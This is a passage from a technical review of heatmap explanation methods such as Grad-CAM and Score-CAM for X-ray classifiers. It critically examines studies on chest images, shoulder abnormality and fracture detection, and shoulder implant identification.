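Wang and colleagues objected to gradients for two reasons. The first is saturation. A sigmoid is nearly flat at high and low scores, and a ReLU is completely flat below zero, so a gradient can almost vanish even when the feature matters. The second is what they call "false confidence", where a feature map has a larger weight than another but contributes less to the class score. In one photograph, they compared three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they used each map as a mask, the one with the largest weight raised the class score least.

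Neither objection is strong for a chest X-ray classifier that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The gradient of its class score with respect to the last feature maps is constant, so it cannot saturate. If the software differentiates a sigmoid probability instead, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and rescaling the heatmap removes the effect. The false confidence objection is weak because a Grad-CAM weight measures the effect of one unit of activation, and Grad-CAM multiplies it by the activation to make the heatmap. A feature map with a large weight and low activations can therefore rightly contribute less than one with a small weight and high activations.

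### Results on photographs

Wang and colleagues originally tested Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG16, a network with several fully connected layers, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the half of each image that the heatmap marked as most important and measured how far the class probability fell. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. On 500 other photographs, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat fell inside the box around the object, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. The first test somewhat favors Score-CAM because Score-CAM also chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the class score.

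In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) repeated the average-drop test on more kinds of networks, again with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A lower average drop is better.

| Networks | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 (global average pooling and one linear layer) | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 (several fully connected layers) | 19.1% | 16.8% |
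| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 (transformers) | 78.5% | 15.3% |

Score-CAM did better on the VGG networks and far better on the transformers, but slightly worse on the networks for which Grad-CAM's weights are exact. Its advantage in localization was not consistent either. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) compared the two methods in the pointing game, using a ResNet-50 on photographs of everyday scenes. Score-CAM hit the object 51.0% of the time and Grad-CAM 56.7%.

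### The cost, and the trouble with masked radiographs

Score-CAM runs the network once per feature map, or about 1,024 times for the last layer of a DenseNet-121. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.46 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. The delay hardly matters for a single patient, but at those speeds, mapping all of ChestX-ray14 would take a little over three days with Score-CAM and under an hour with Grad-CAM. The masks are the same for every class, and each run returns all the class scores, so one set of runs is enough for all 14 findings.

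The masked images are a more serious problem. No radiograph in the training data shows one patch of chest fading to black on all sides, so a network's output on such an image may be unreliable. The score depends partly on what is in the patch and partly on how the network responds to an unfamiliar kind of image, and Score-CAM cannot separate the two.

Black also indicates air on a radiograph, so darkening a hazy area of lung can make it look healthier, and darkening it further might suggest a pneumothorax. If the software applies the mask after subtracting the average brightness, the hidden areas turn gray instead, which could resemble fluid. Some findings also depend on comparing distant parts of the image. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest, but a mask that keeps only the heart removes the chest wall needed for that comparison.

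Zhang and colleagues fill the hidden areas with a heavily blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp artificial edges. This probably works better for a thin fracture line, which blurring erases, than for an enlarged heart, whose outline would still be visible in the blurred copy.

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero inside the network, rather than masking the image, and measures how far the score falls. Khadka and colleagues consider zero a natural reference value for feature maps, whereas a neutral pixel value is hard to define. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the fall is exactly *w*ₖ times the feature map's mean, which is that map's contribution to the score.

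### Other ways to choose the weights

Grad-CAM++ keeps gradients but averages only the positive ones, giving some cells more influence than others, so that it can mark several objects of the same class. FD-CAM (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines gradients with score changes. For each feature map, it groups the 5% of maps most similar to it, because switching off one map may change little if its near-duplicates stay on. It then averages the fall in the score when the whole group is off and the score when only that group is on. After rescaling this average (*ŝ*) and the Grad-CAM weight (*α̂*) to run from 0 to 1, it uses *α̂* × e^*ŝ* − 0.5 as the final weight. Li and colleagues chose the 0.5 by trial, to allow negative weights. On photographs, FD-CAM scored 0.453 on a combined test of inserting and deleting pixels, compared with 0.436 for Score-CAM and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Group-CAM, by Zhang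 and colleagues, merges gradient-weighted feature maps into 32 masks and weights those by score, which cuts the time to 0.09 seconds per image.

### Comparisons on radiographs

Khadka and colleagues also compared these methods on about 1,000 chest images from ChestX-ray14, using a DenseNet-121 and the radiologists' boxes. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the box divided by the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that is highlighted.

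| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Score-CAM | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.567 |
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |

Score-CAM was no better than Grad-CAM here, and both overlapped the boxes poorly. DD-CAM, Khadka and colleagues' method, uses only a small set of feature maps, enough to preserve the prediction. Layer-CAM weights each activation by its own gradient and, like Grad-CAM++, ignores negative gradients. This may explain why these two methods cover more of the box, since evidence against the finding no longer cancels any heat. If so, their higher IoU comes from leaving out part of the calculation and doesn't make them more faithful.

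Experts have rated Score-CAM slightly higher than Grad-CAM. *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography* (Dusza, Banzato and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods using veterinarians' ratings of heatmaps on animal X-rays. Score-CAM averaged 2.40 and Grad-CAM 2.07, but Score-CAM's ratings varied the most of all eleven. Score-CAM ranked first for alveolar pattern, a sign that the lung's air sacs have filled, with 3.36 against 2.11 for Grad-CAM. For enlarged hearts, the scores were closer, at 2.33 and 2.11.

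These ratings look noisy. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and with that network's standard head, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical heatmaps when applied to the last feature maps. Yet the veterinarians rated HiResCAM 2.67 and Grad-CAM 2.11 for enlarged hearts. If Dusza and colleagues used the standard head and that layer, this difference is entirely rating noise, and it is larger than the overall difference between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM.

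Other recent X-ray studies add little to the comparison. *LXNet* (2026) shows Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LIME maps for nine categories of lung disease and, from selected examples, describes the Score-CAM maps as smoother and less noisy. Smoothness is weak evidence of faithfulness, because when the softmax weights are nearly equal, Score-CAM approaches a plain average of all the feature maps, which would look smooth whatever the network relied on. In *CF-CAM*, He, Pan and Yao (2025) report that their own gradient-based variant outperformed earlier methods on tuberculosis X-rays, but they set aside only a tenth of the collection's 662 images for testing.

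Comparisons can also mislead when the methods use different layers. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested a range of methods, including Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, on photographs. Some apparent differences essentially vanished once they applied the methods to the same layer. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (2026) likewise computes Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM from the same feature maps, those just before pooling.

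### What "Score-Grad-CAM" probably means

Alzubaidi and colleagues caption several shoulder figures "Grad-CAM and Score-Grad-CAM". Despite its name, Score-Grad-CAM more likely refers to an ordinary Grad-CAM map shown with the classifier's confidence than to Score-CAM or a combined method like FD-CAM.

Their methods section describes Grad-CAM, LIME and a display of the network's activations, but doesn't mention masking the image with feature maps. Another caption reads "LIME and Score-LIME". Score-CAM is a way of weighting feature maps, which LIME does not use, so "Score-LIME" can't be a LIME version of it. But a confidence value can accompany either kind of map, and the text discusses the maps and confidence values together, as when it reports a correct prediction with 100% confidence for the LIME figure.

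Another possible origin of the name is the software. Alzubaidi and colleagues ran their experiments in MATLAB 2022a, and MathWorks uses the name `scoreMap` for the heatmap in its documentation for *gradCAM*, MATLAB's built-in Grad-CAM function. It uses the same name for the LIME map in its documentation for *imageLIME*. If the name came from there, "Score-Grad-CAM" would still be plain Grad-CAM.

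This remains an inference, because neither the captions nor the methods section defines the term. The study's use of MATLAB doesn't rule out Score-CAM, since Kenta's *Explainable AI with Score-CAM* had provided code for it on MathWorks' site by December 2021. But the shoulder study doesn't describe masks or score-based weights, so it isn't evidence of how Score-CAM performs. Agreement between a "Grad-CAM" panel and a "Score-Grad-CAM" panel also doesn't show that two different methods reached the same result.

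## What have heatmaps shown about classifiers of shoulder fractures and other abnormalities?

Alzubaidi and colleagues, whose study introduced the name "Score-Grad-CAM", also report an unusually high accuracy for shoulder X-rays. Their classifier agreed with the MURA label, "normal" or "abnormal", on 99.2% of 563 test images, and they offer heatmaps as evidence that it relies on the right part of the shoulder. The strength of this evidence depends on which classifier produced the heatmaps.

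### How the classifier reached 99.2%

Alzubaidi and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks: Xception, Inception-ResNetV2, MobileNetV2, EfficientNetB0, DenseNet201, ResNet101 and NASNetLarge. The training set had 8,379 shoulder images, part of which they kept for validation. They trained each network under four schemes, which differ in what the network learned before training on shoulder images.

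Each trained network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. To combine the networks, Alzubaidi and colleagues then joined the seven lists and trained a logistic regression on the combined list. The regression computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a sigmoid.

| Training scheme | Accuracy of the seven single networks | Accuracy of logistic regression on the fused features |
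|---|---|---|
| Shoulder images only | 51.3–63.0% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, then shoulders | 65.7–72.6% | 78.5% |
| Other MURA body parts, then shoulders | 71.2–76.7% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, then other body parts, then shoulders | 72.4–77.6% | 99.2% |

Training on the other body parts as well as ImageNet improved every network by 2 to 9 percentage points. Fusion had a much larger effect, but only for networks that had trained on other body parts. Under the last scheme, the best single network misclassified 126 of the 563 images, while the fused classifier misclassified four. Six other types of classifier scored between 97.2% and 99.1% on the same fused features, so the choice of logistic regression made little difference.

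Alzubaidi and colleagues attribute the jump to the networks extracting complementary features. They don't report how accuracy changes as networks are added one at a time, and they leave tests on other datasets for future work, so the cause of the jump is still unclear.

The 99.2% figure is also far above human agreement with the same kind of label. Three orthopedic surgeons who classified the 563 images averaged 79.1%, and Oakden-Rayner disagreed with many of MURA's shoulder labels when reviewing the dataset. MURA also labels whole studies rather than single images, so a view that looks normal counts as "abnormal" if another view in the study shows a fracture. The 99.2% could still be correct, because a network may detect patterns that people miss, but these discrepancies make it more important to know which patterns the classifier uses.

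No replication, correction or critique of the result appears to have been published. In the nearest comparison, *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning*, Shah, Wajid and colleagues (2026) combined a convolutional network with a transformer and reached 80.8% on a shoulder test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images. They list the 99.2% in the same table. Alammar et al. (2026), in *Improving robustness in X-ray image classification through attention mechanisms*, also used X-ray pretraining and fused features and reached 95.48% on MURA, but their images show the wrist and upper arm, so this doesn't replicate the shoulder result. Independent replication would be especially useful because a medical technology company supported the shoulder study and employs Alzubaidi part-time, according to an announcement by the university, QUT.

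### Which model do the heatmaps explain?

Alzubaidi and colleagues attribute their best heatmaps to "the model with S4", their name for the last scheme in the table. This could be any of the seven networks or the fused classifier, and they don't say which. In their methods section, they describe Grad-CAM as a way to explain a network trained on images and don't mention extending it to fused features. The maps therefore probably come from a single network, whose accuracy would be at most 77.6%.

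If the heatmaps came from the best single network, they can't explain the fused classifier's 99.2% accuracy. The single network made 126 errors and the fused classifier made four, so they must have disagreed on at least 122 images, more than a fifth of the test set. On those images, the single network's heatmap would explain a decision that the fused classifier didn't make.

A heatmap for the fused classifier is possible in principle. If the features are the means of each network's last feature maps, the fused score is

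*z* = *b* + Σₙ Σₖ *β*ₙₖ*m*ₙₖ

where *m*ₙₖ is the mean of feature map *k* in network *n*, and *β*ₙₖ is the weight that the logistic regression gives it. This has the same form as the score of a network with global average pooling, so replacing each mean with its feature map gives one class activation map per network. Enlarging the seven maps to the same size and adding them, before any ReLU, would show where the combined evidence lies. One network's map could be hot over the fracture while the other six outweigh it, and only the combined map would reveal this.

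Miranda Bautista, Llorente Peris and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable deep learning for rotator cuff calcific tendinopathy diagnosis*, were clearer about a similar design. They trained a network to detect calcium deposits in the tendons around the shoulder, then trained classical classifiers on its features. They used Grad-CAM only for the network and SHAP for the classical classifier. SHAP ranked inputs such as "feature_71", which they acknowledge have no direct meaning for a clinician. The classical classifier was no better than the network alone, with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.956 on images from the same hospital. They used features from one network rather than seven, so their result doesn't rule out a larger gain from fusion.

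The choice of network also affects how a heatmap looks. *Classification and Visualisation of Normal and Abnormal Radiographs*, which compares networks on MURA wrist images, describes the maps from ResNet-50 as more "broad-brushed" than those from Inception-ResNet-v2. A tidy map could therefore partly reflect the network's design, and readers need to know which network produced it to allow for this.

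### A circle and three questions

The shoulder study's heatmap evidence is mostly selected examples. For several images, a domain expert circled the region of interest. In one normal and one abnormal example, the network trained only on shoulder images gave the wrong answer, and its heatmap highlighted areas outside the circle. The network trained on ImageNet and then on shoulder images classified both correctly but with low confidence, and much of the area it highlighted was also outside the circle. The network that had also trained on other body parts classified both correctly with high confidence, and the area it highlighted was inside the circle. An appendix adds Grad-CAM figures for seven normal and six abnormal images.

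Examples like these can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. Even the best single network misclassified 22% of the test images, so a random sample of its heatmaps should include many from misclassified images. Alzubaidi and colleagues print the four images that the fused classifier got wrong but don't discuss heatmaps for them.

The circles on normal images are also hard to interpret. These images have no lesion to circle, so a circle can only show where the expert would look for one. A reader has to check all the visible bone before calling a shoulder normal, and heat in one part of the joint doesn't show that the network did so.

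Alzubaidi and colleagues also asked domain experts whether they would expect the highlighted regions and whether the regions matched known patterns. The experts answered yes to both, but said that some of the maps showed something anomalous or unexpected. The researchers don't report the number of experts or maps, or how many maps seemed unexpected. They also don't describe any blinding, so the experts may have known which maps came from the proposed method.

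The same team took much more care when comparing the classifier with surgeons. They shuffled the images, tested each surgeon alone on a separate day and recorded every answer. In a similar test of the heatmaps, experts could rate a mix of maps from the proposed network, the comparison networks and other patients' images, without knowing the source of each. If they approved the mismatched maps almost as often as the matched ones, their approval would be little evidence about the network.

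Alzubaidi and colleagues also cite the proposed method's confidence as a reason to trust it. They argue that high-confidence predictions can be trusted, unlike those with confidence in the 50s. But high confidence is only useful if such predictions are usually right. In the Xception-Swin study, Shah and colleagues found an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on shoulder images. They tested a different network, but their result shows that confidence can be badly calibrated on this dataset.

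### Erasing the letters and the background

The shoulder study has better evidence in a short section on robustness, where Alzubaidi and colleagues edited images and ran the networks again. The network trained on ImageNet and then shoulders, whose heatmaps often fell outside the circle, classified two normal images correctly, but classified them as abnormal after the researchers removed the letters printed on the film. The network that had also trained on other body parts classified them correctly with and without the letters.

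They used a third, abnormal image to test the effect of the background. The comparison network classified it correctly with high confidence, but the area highlighted by the heatmap was outside the circle. When they removed the background, the network classified the shoulder as normal, again with high confidence.

Unlike the circles, these edits test faithfulness directly. The heatmap suggested that the network was using something outside the joint, and the edit showed that its answer did depend on something there. Such a cue is a shortcut if it predicts the label without being a sign of disease. Researchers have studied shortcuts more thoroughly in chest X-ray models. The background case is especially informative because the network was confident before the edit, so a trivial disturbance probably wouldn't have reversed its answer.

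The tests have weaknesses. Erasing letters can leave an unnatural patch, and if the network's score is near the decision threshold, any edit might change the prediction. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere would control for this. Removing the whole background changes the image even more, and the result may look unlike anything in the training data.

The proposed network's stability shows that the letters didn't determine its answer on those images, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the bone. Alzubaidi and colleagues could have tested this by covering the joint and checking whether the network's confidence fell.

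The published examples of these edits also cover only a few images, although QUT's announcement quotes one of the researchers as saying that the framework "has been validated against several potential biases". Erasing the letters from every test image that has them, and counting how many of each network's answers change, would show how much it relies on them.

### A map on metal

MURA's "abnormal" label is also a problem because it covers more than fractures, so a heatmap can be right for the label without showing a fracture. The surgeons in the shoulder study listed bone spurs, narrowed joints and badly positioned implants among the abnormalities they saw. The label's breadth led to some of their "errors", as when they called several shoulders abnormal because of mild arthritis but the MURA label was "normal".

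Networks trained on such labels learn some abnormalities much better than others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a DenseNet-169 on MURA's normal and abnormal labels, then used a radiologist's more detailed labels to score each type of abnormality separately. The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.98 for metal hardware, even though only 11% of the cases contained metal.

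Two of the four example heatmaps that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with MURA show bones with screws or plates. Hardware counts as abnormal, so both maps fit the label, but neither shows whether the network can find a fracture. If a patient with a plate from an old, healed fracture broke the same arm again a few centimeters from the plate, the network could call the image abnormal and the heatmap could highlight the plate. The label would be correct, and the map might accurately show what the network relied on, but the doctor would learn nothing about the new fracture.

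According to Shah and colleagues' review of earlier work, Lysdahlgaard trained 20 networks each for the wrist and the elbow, and compared their Grad-CAM maps with marked regions separately for metal and fractures. The comparison used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a score of 1 means perfect overlap. Depending on the network, wrist scores were 0.08 to 0.14 for metal and 0.41 to 0.73 for fractures, and elbow scores were 0.05 to 0.10 for metal and 0.18 to 0.84 for fractures.

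A coarse heatmap will always overlap poorly with a thin screw because most of the heat falls around it, so the networks may have used the metal despite its low scores. Good localization also doesn't guarantee good classification. The best overlap with an elbow fracture was 0.84, but the most accurate elbow network classified only 73% of test images correctly.

Labeling hardware separately from fractures solves part of the problem. In *Deep learning for accurately recognizing common causes of shoulder pain on radiographs*, Grauhan, Niehues and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on 2,700 shoulder images labeled for six findings, including fractures, fixation hardware and joint replacements. They included the metal labels because hardware often appears with fractures. The AUROC was 0.998 for fixation hardware and 1.0 for joint replacements, but 0.871 for fractures.

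A classifier that scores each abnormality separately can produce a heatmap for each one. Grauhan and colleagues show a shoulder with both a fracture and fixation hardware, where the fracture map highlights the break and the hardware map highlights the metal. These two maps are much more useful than a single map for "abnormal", and they suggest using such maps to check that a fracture detector isn't just detecting metal. But they displayed selected maps and didn't measure how often the fracture map avoided the metal. In one of their error examples, the model falsely predicted a fracture and the heatmap highlighted the sharp edges of the image, which they suggest may have caused the error.

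### Later shoulder studies

More recent studies use more explanation methods but have seldom measured the resulting maps. *Explainable Deep Learning for Shoulder Fracture Detection* (Shah, Wajid and colleagues, 2026) compared five convolutional networks on shoulder X-rays from MURA. EfficientNet-B0 did best, with an accuracy of 88.45%. The study added Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion maps to show "decision-critical regions", but its abstract reports no measurements of the maps. The title refers to fractures, although MURA's labels don't separate fractures from other abnormalities.

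The abstract describes the network's kappa of 0.77 as similar to or better than the scores of MURA's three radiologists, but all three scored higher. In the Xception-Swin study, Shah and colleagues themselves warn that such comparisons aren't direct, because the radiologists read a private test set. They also treat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion maps as aids to visual inspection.

Miranda Bautista and colleagues' study of calcium deposits has stronger evidence of accuracy. They trained a network on 4,268 images from one Spanish hospital and tested it on 308 from another, where its AUROC was 0.940. They excluded patients with implants or previous shoulder surgery, so the network couldn't use surgical hardware as a cue. They published heatmaps for three false positives and three false negatives alongside correct cases.

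Their heatmap evidence is still qualitative. They write that the heat "consistently corresponded" to the rotator cuff in patients with deposits, but report no count or overlap score. In healthy shoulders, they saw heat across the socket, the ball of the joint and the space above it, and concluded that the network searches these areas and uses normal anatomy to rule out disease.

The network's design makes this conclusion doubtful. Like the knee-implant network of Mills and colleagues, it has a single output that rises with evidence of deposits, so ordinary Grad-CAM highlights that evidence even when the shoulder is healthy. The team doesn't mention reversing the sign of the gradients for healthy shoulders, so the warm areas in those heatmaps are probably places that slightly raised the score for deposits.

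The network also uses global max pooling, so Grad-CAM can color several areas when only one of them affected the score, as in the heel-fracture networks. The apparent search across the joint may therefore come partly from how Grad-CAM is calculated. Miranda Bautista and colleagues caution that the maps show associations and may highlight regions that don't cause the decision.

Heatmaps that highlight ordinary anatomy can be hard to interpret even when a fracture is present. *A Deep Learning Algorithm to Detect Proximal Humerus Fractures on Radiographs* reports saliency maps that followed the outline of the humeral head, with heat on the surgical neck and on the greater tuberosity, a bony bump where tendons attach. Fractures often occur at these two sites, so the maps are plausible. But every shoulder has this outline, so the network could have responded to a break in the bone or just to the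 bone's edge. Comparing the maps with those from healthy shoulders would help show which it was.

### A small count

A study of hip fractures shows that a basic measurement of heatmaps takes little effort. Sato, Takegami and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, trained an EfficientNet-B4 on images of broken and unbroken hips, and it classified 96.1% of 1,000 test images correctly. They then randomly chose 40 correctly classified images, half with fractures, and counted a heatmap as showing a fracture if its hottest area lay over a defined stretch of the thigh bone, starting at its head.

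One surgeon scored the heatmaps. The hottest area matched the fracture site in all 20 fracture images, and it lay away from the areas where hip fractures occur in 19 of the 20 images without a fracture. Sato and colleagues report this as 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The surgeon gave the same scores two weeks later.

This is better evidence than a few chosen pictures because it has a rule, a random sample and a count that could have been low. But the sample is only 20 images, so even with 20 hits out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 83%. The scorer was also one of the two surgeons who had labeled the fractures. He repeated his own scores, which tests his consistency but not whether another surgeon would agree.

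The sample also left out the network's 39 errors, where heatmaps might have been most informative. The network missed 24 fractures, 21 of them only slightly displaced. Sato and colleagues' count can't show whether the heat on the missed fractures was too weak or absent.

For normal images, Sato and colleagues counted a map as correct if the heat stayed away from the likely fracture sites, whereas Alzubaidi and colleagues, in the shoulder study, wanted it inside the circled region. Both rules sound reasonable, since a normal hip has no fracture to mark but a reader must look at the bone to know that. Without an agreed rule, researchers can find a reason to approve almost any map of a normal image, so they should at least choose the rule before they see the results.

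### Training a network to draw boxes

A network can be trained directly to show a doctor where a fracture is. In *A Deep Learning–Based Ensemble System for Automated Shoulder Fracture Detection*, Hemanth Kumar M, Karthika M and colleagues (2025) trained three object detectors on about 10,000 shoulder X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the fractures. One of them, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain a fracture, then classifies each region and adjusts the edges of its box. Its training penalizes both wrong labels and badly placed boxes, whereas the classifiers behind Grad-CAM maps are not trained to locate anything.

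Hemanth Kumar M and colleagues graded the predicted boxes with a form of average precision that counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the radiologist's box is at least 0.5. They ranked the boxes by confidence and averaged the precision as recall increased, so false boxes and missed fractures both lowered the score.

The results need some caution because the paper gives two sets of figures for its best combination of detectors on the 207 test images. A table lists an accuracy of 95.5% and an average precision of 0.955, while the text gives 90.82% and 0.915. The lower figures are more likely to be right, because 188 correct images out of 207 gives 90.82%, while no whole number of correct images gives 95.5%. The paper also mentions heatmap overlays as an aid to interpretation, but it evaluates only the boxes.

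Training a detector requires boxes drawn by radiologists, and MURA has none. The boxes a detector outputs also don't explain its reasoning. It might place a box correctly because it detected the break in the bone, or because it learned that fractures usually occur at the neck of the humerus and responded to some other sign of injury. But a box marks a specific location for the fracture, which a doctor can check against the X-ray without knowing how the network chose it.

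## What can a heatmap show when the task is to name a shoulder implant?

On MURA, a heatmap that highlights metal can mean that the network responded to an old plate instead of a new fracture. But classifiers that identify the manufacturer of a shoulder implant are supposed to respond to the metal. Highlighting the implant is therefore the minimum to expect from their heatmaps, and it reveals little about how the network distinguishes one manufacturer from another.

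### Why surgeons need the name

A standard shoulder implant replaces the ball of the joint with a metal head on a stem that fits inside the humerus. A reverse implant puts the ball on the shoulder blade and the socket on the humerus. Either kind can loosen, dislocate or become infected, and a surgeon may have to replace parts of it years later. Yang, Grove and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence Approach to Automatically Identify Reverse Shoulder Arthroplasty* that surgeons must request the right instruments and parts before such an operation.

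The report of the first operation usually names the implant, but the operation may have taken place abroad or the hospital may have lost the record. The surgeon then compares the radiograph by eye with pictures of known implants, such as those on the *DePuy, Global Unite* page of the American Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons' image library. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Recognition of Different Types of Shoulder Implants in X-ray Scans* (Sultan, Owais and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 88% of joint replacement surgeons called identifying the implant a critical obstacle to treatment.

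### From 80% to 99% on one small collection

*Classifying shoulder implants in X-ray images using deep learning* (Urban, Porhemmat and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set of 597 implant images that most later studies use. It covers 16 models from four makers: Cofield, Depuy, Tornier and Zimmer. Each model had too few images to train on, so the classifier identifies only the maker, and a surgeon would still have to work out the model.

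They tested their networks with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into ten parts, tests on each part after training on the other nine, and averages the results. Always answering "Depuy" would be right 49.2% of the time. Networks trained only on the implant images reached 52% to 57% accuracy, and those pretrained on ImageNet reached 74% to 80%.

Sultan and colleagues then joined the features of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-201 and trained on 36 rotated copies of each image. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Solution in Personalized Computer-Aided Arthroscopy of Shoulder Prostheses* (Sultan, Owais and colleagues, 2022), by most of the same team, combines modified versions of Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2 into a network called IMFC-Net. Sivari, Güzel and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Hybrid Machine Learning Based System to Classify Shoulder Implant Manufacturers*, trained a logistic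 regression on DenseNet-201 features. Alzubaidi, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *SSP*, pretrained networks on unlabeled grayscale medical images before training them on implants. Their best result came from a support vector machine classifier trained on Xception features.

Three more recent studies used larger hospital collections. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Identification of Total Shoulder Arthroplasty Implants* (2023), Kunze, Jang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to recognize 20 implant models from eight makers. Yang and colleagues classified four reverse designs. *Artificial intelligence to automatically identify reverse shoulder arthroplasty implant brands* (2025) covers eight reverse brands.

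| Study | Classes | Images | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and colleagues | 4 makers | 597 | Ten-fold cross-validation | 80.4% |
| Sultan and colleagues, 2021 | 4 makers | 597 | Ten-fold cross-validation | 85.9% |
| Sultan and colleagues, 2022 | 4 makers | 597 | Ten-fold cross-validation | 89.1% |
| Sivari and colleagues | 4 makers | 597 | 60 held-out images | 95.1% |
| Alzubaidi and colleagues, *SSP* | 4 makers | Small public set | Not described in the abstract | 99.2% |
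| Kunze and colleagues | 20 models | 1,260 | 252 held-out images | 97.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 designs | 4,067 | 677 held-out images | 97.9% |
| *Artificial intelligence to automatically identify reverse shoulder arthroplasty implant brands* | 8 brands | 5,256 | Held-out images | 95.8% |

The first five rows come from different tests, so their apparent steady progress may not be real. With 60 test images, each mistake lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Sivari and colleagues also cite a study by Efeoğlu and Tuna on three of the four makers, in which one classifier scored 100% without cross-validation and 74% with it.

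The SSP result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Alzubaidi and colleagues report 96.6% for a small network trained from scratch, while Urban and colleagues report 56.0% for theirs. That gap is larger than any gain Urban and colleagues got from pretraining, so the two studies probably differ in how they trained or tested their networks.

None of the three hospital studies reports testing its classifier at a hospital that supplied no training images. Such tests exist for hip and knee implants. Karnuta, Murphy and colleagues describe a multicenter external validation on more than two million radiographs in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Implant Identification in Total Hip Arthroplasty*, and Karnuta, Shaikh and colleagues describe one on more than 3.5 million in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Implant Identification in Knee Arthroplasty*. No equivalent for shoulder implants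 appears to have been published.

### What the published maps mark

Sultan and colleagues' 2021 study shows activation maps from five successive stages of each of its two networks, using one example image per maker. DenseNet's final maps fall on the head of the implant, which the researchers consider its most distinctive part, and they conclude that DenseNet learned the features well. In the 2022 study, the Grad-CAM maps of the Inception-based network also fall on the head, and the researchers conclude that the network found the distinguishing part for every maker.

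The study of eight brands of reverse shoulder implant reports heat around the center screw, the ball, the tray on top of the humerus and the tip of the stem. These areas span the implant from end to end, so the same description would fit almost any classifier that responds to metal.

In both studies, Sultan and colleagues also use the maps to explain differences in accuracy, but their explanations conflict, so the size of a map doesn't explain much. In 2021, they said ResNet recognized fewer Tornier implants than DenseNet because its Tornier map was larger and less focused on the head. In 2022, the MobileNet-based network had the larger Tornier map, and they gave its size as the reason for a higher score on Tornier.

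The differences are small, too. ResNet recognized 5.37 percentage points fewer Zimmer implants than DenseNet, which is eight images out of 149. The 2022 difference for Tornier was 3.33 points, or about two images. The 2022 comparison also mixes networks, pairing maps from the modified versions of Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2 with scores from the originals.

None of these maps explains the combined classifier that produced the headline accuracy. A class activation map for that classifier is possible, although Sultan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was impossible because the classifier's output is just four numbers, with no spatial information. Their design allows a combined map, as fused features do in general, because it averages each feature map, joins the two lists of means and applies one linear layer. Both networks end in a 7 × 7 grid, so their maps wouldn't need resizing.

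IMFC-Net lacks this property. Its designers replaced average pooling with an extra convolution and a fully connected layer, which raised the accuracy of the Inception-based part by 1.45 percentage points. The new layers treat the cells of a feature map differently, so Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place. The extra convolution also uses filters as large as the 8 × 8 grid. If the final heatmap comes from that layer, a cell over the implant's head could reflect something near the edge of the X-ray.

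Cropping makes a heatmap that highlights the implant even less informative, because the cropped image contains little else to highlight. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Dental Implant Systems from Two-Dimensional Radiographs* describes a system that crops each image to the implant plus a 15% margin before classifying it. The study shows one Grad-CAM map for each of 12 brands, all from correctly classified implants.

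### Two implants that differ in one fin

When a heatmap is faithful and lies on the implant, the network probably didn't rely on a marker letter in the corner or a caption under the picture. But every maker's implant sits in the same place, so the heatmap's location can't distinguish the evidence for one maker from the evidence for another.

Suppose makers A and B sell implants with the same head and shaft. The only difference is a small fin on the stem, which is square on A's implant and rounded on B's. The classifier also knows makers C and D, whose heads have a different shape. It ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so its scores divide exactly among the regions of the image. For a radiograph of A's implant, the contributions might be:

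| Region | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shaft | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 2 |

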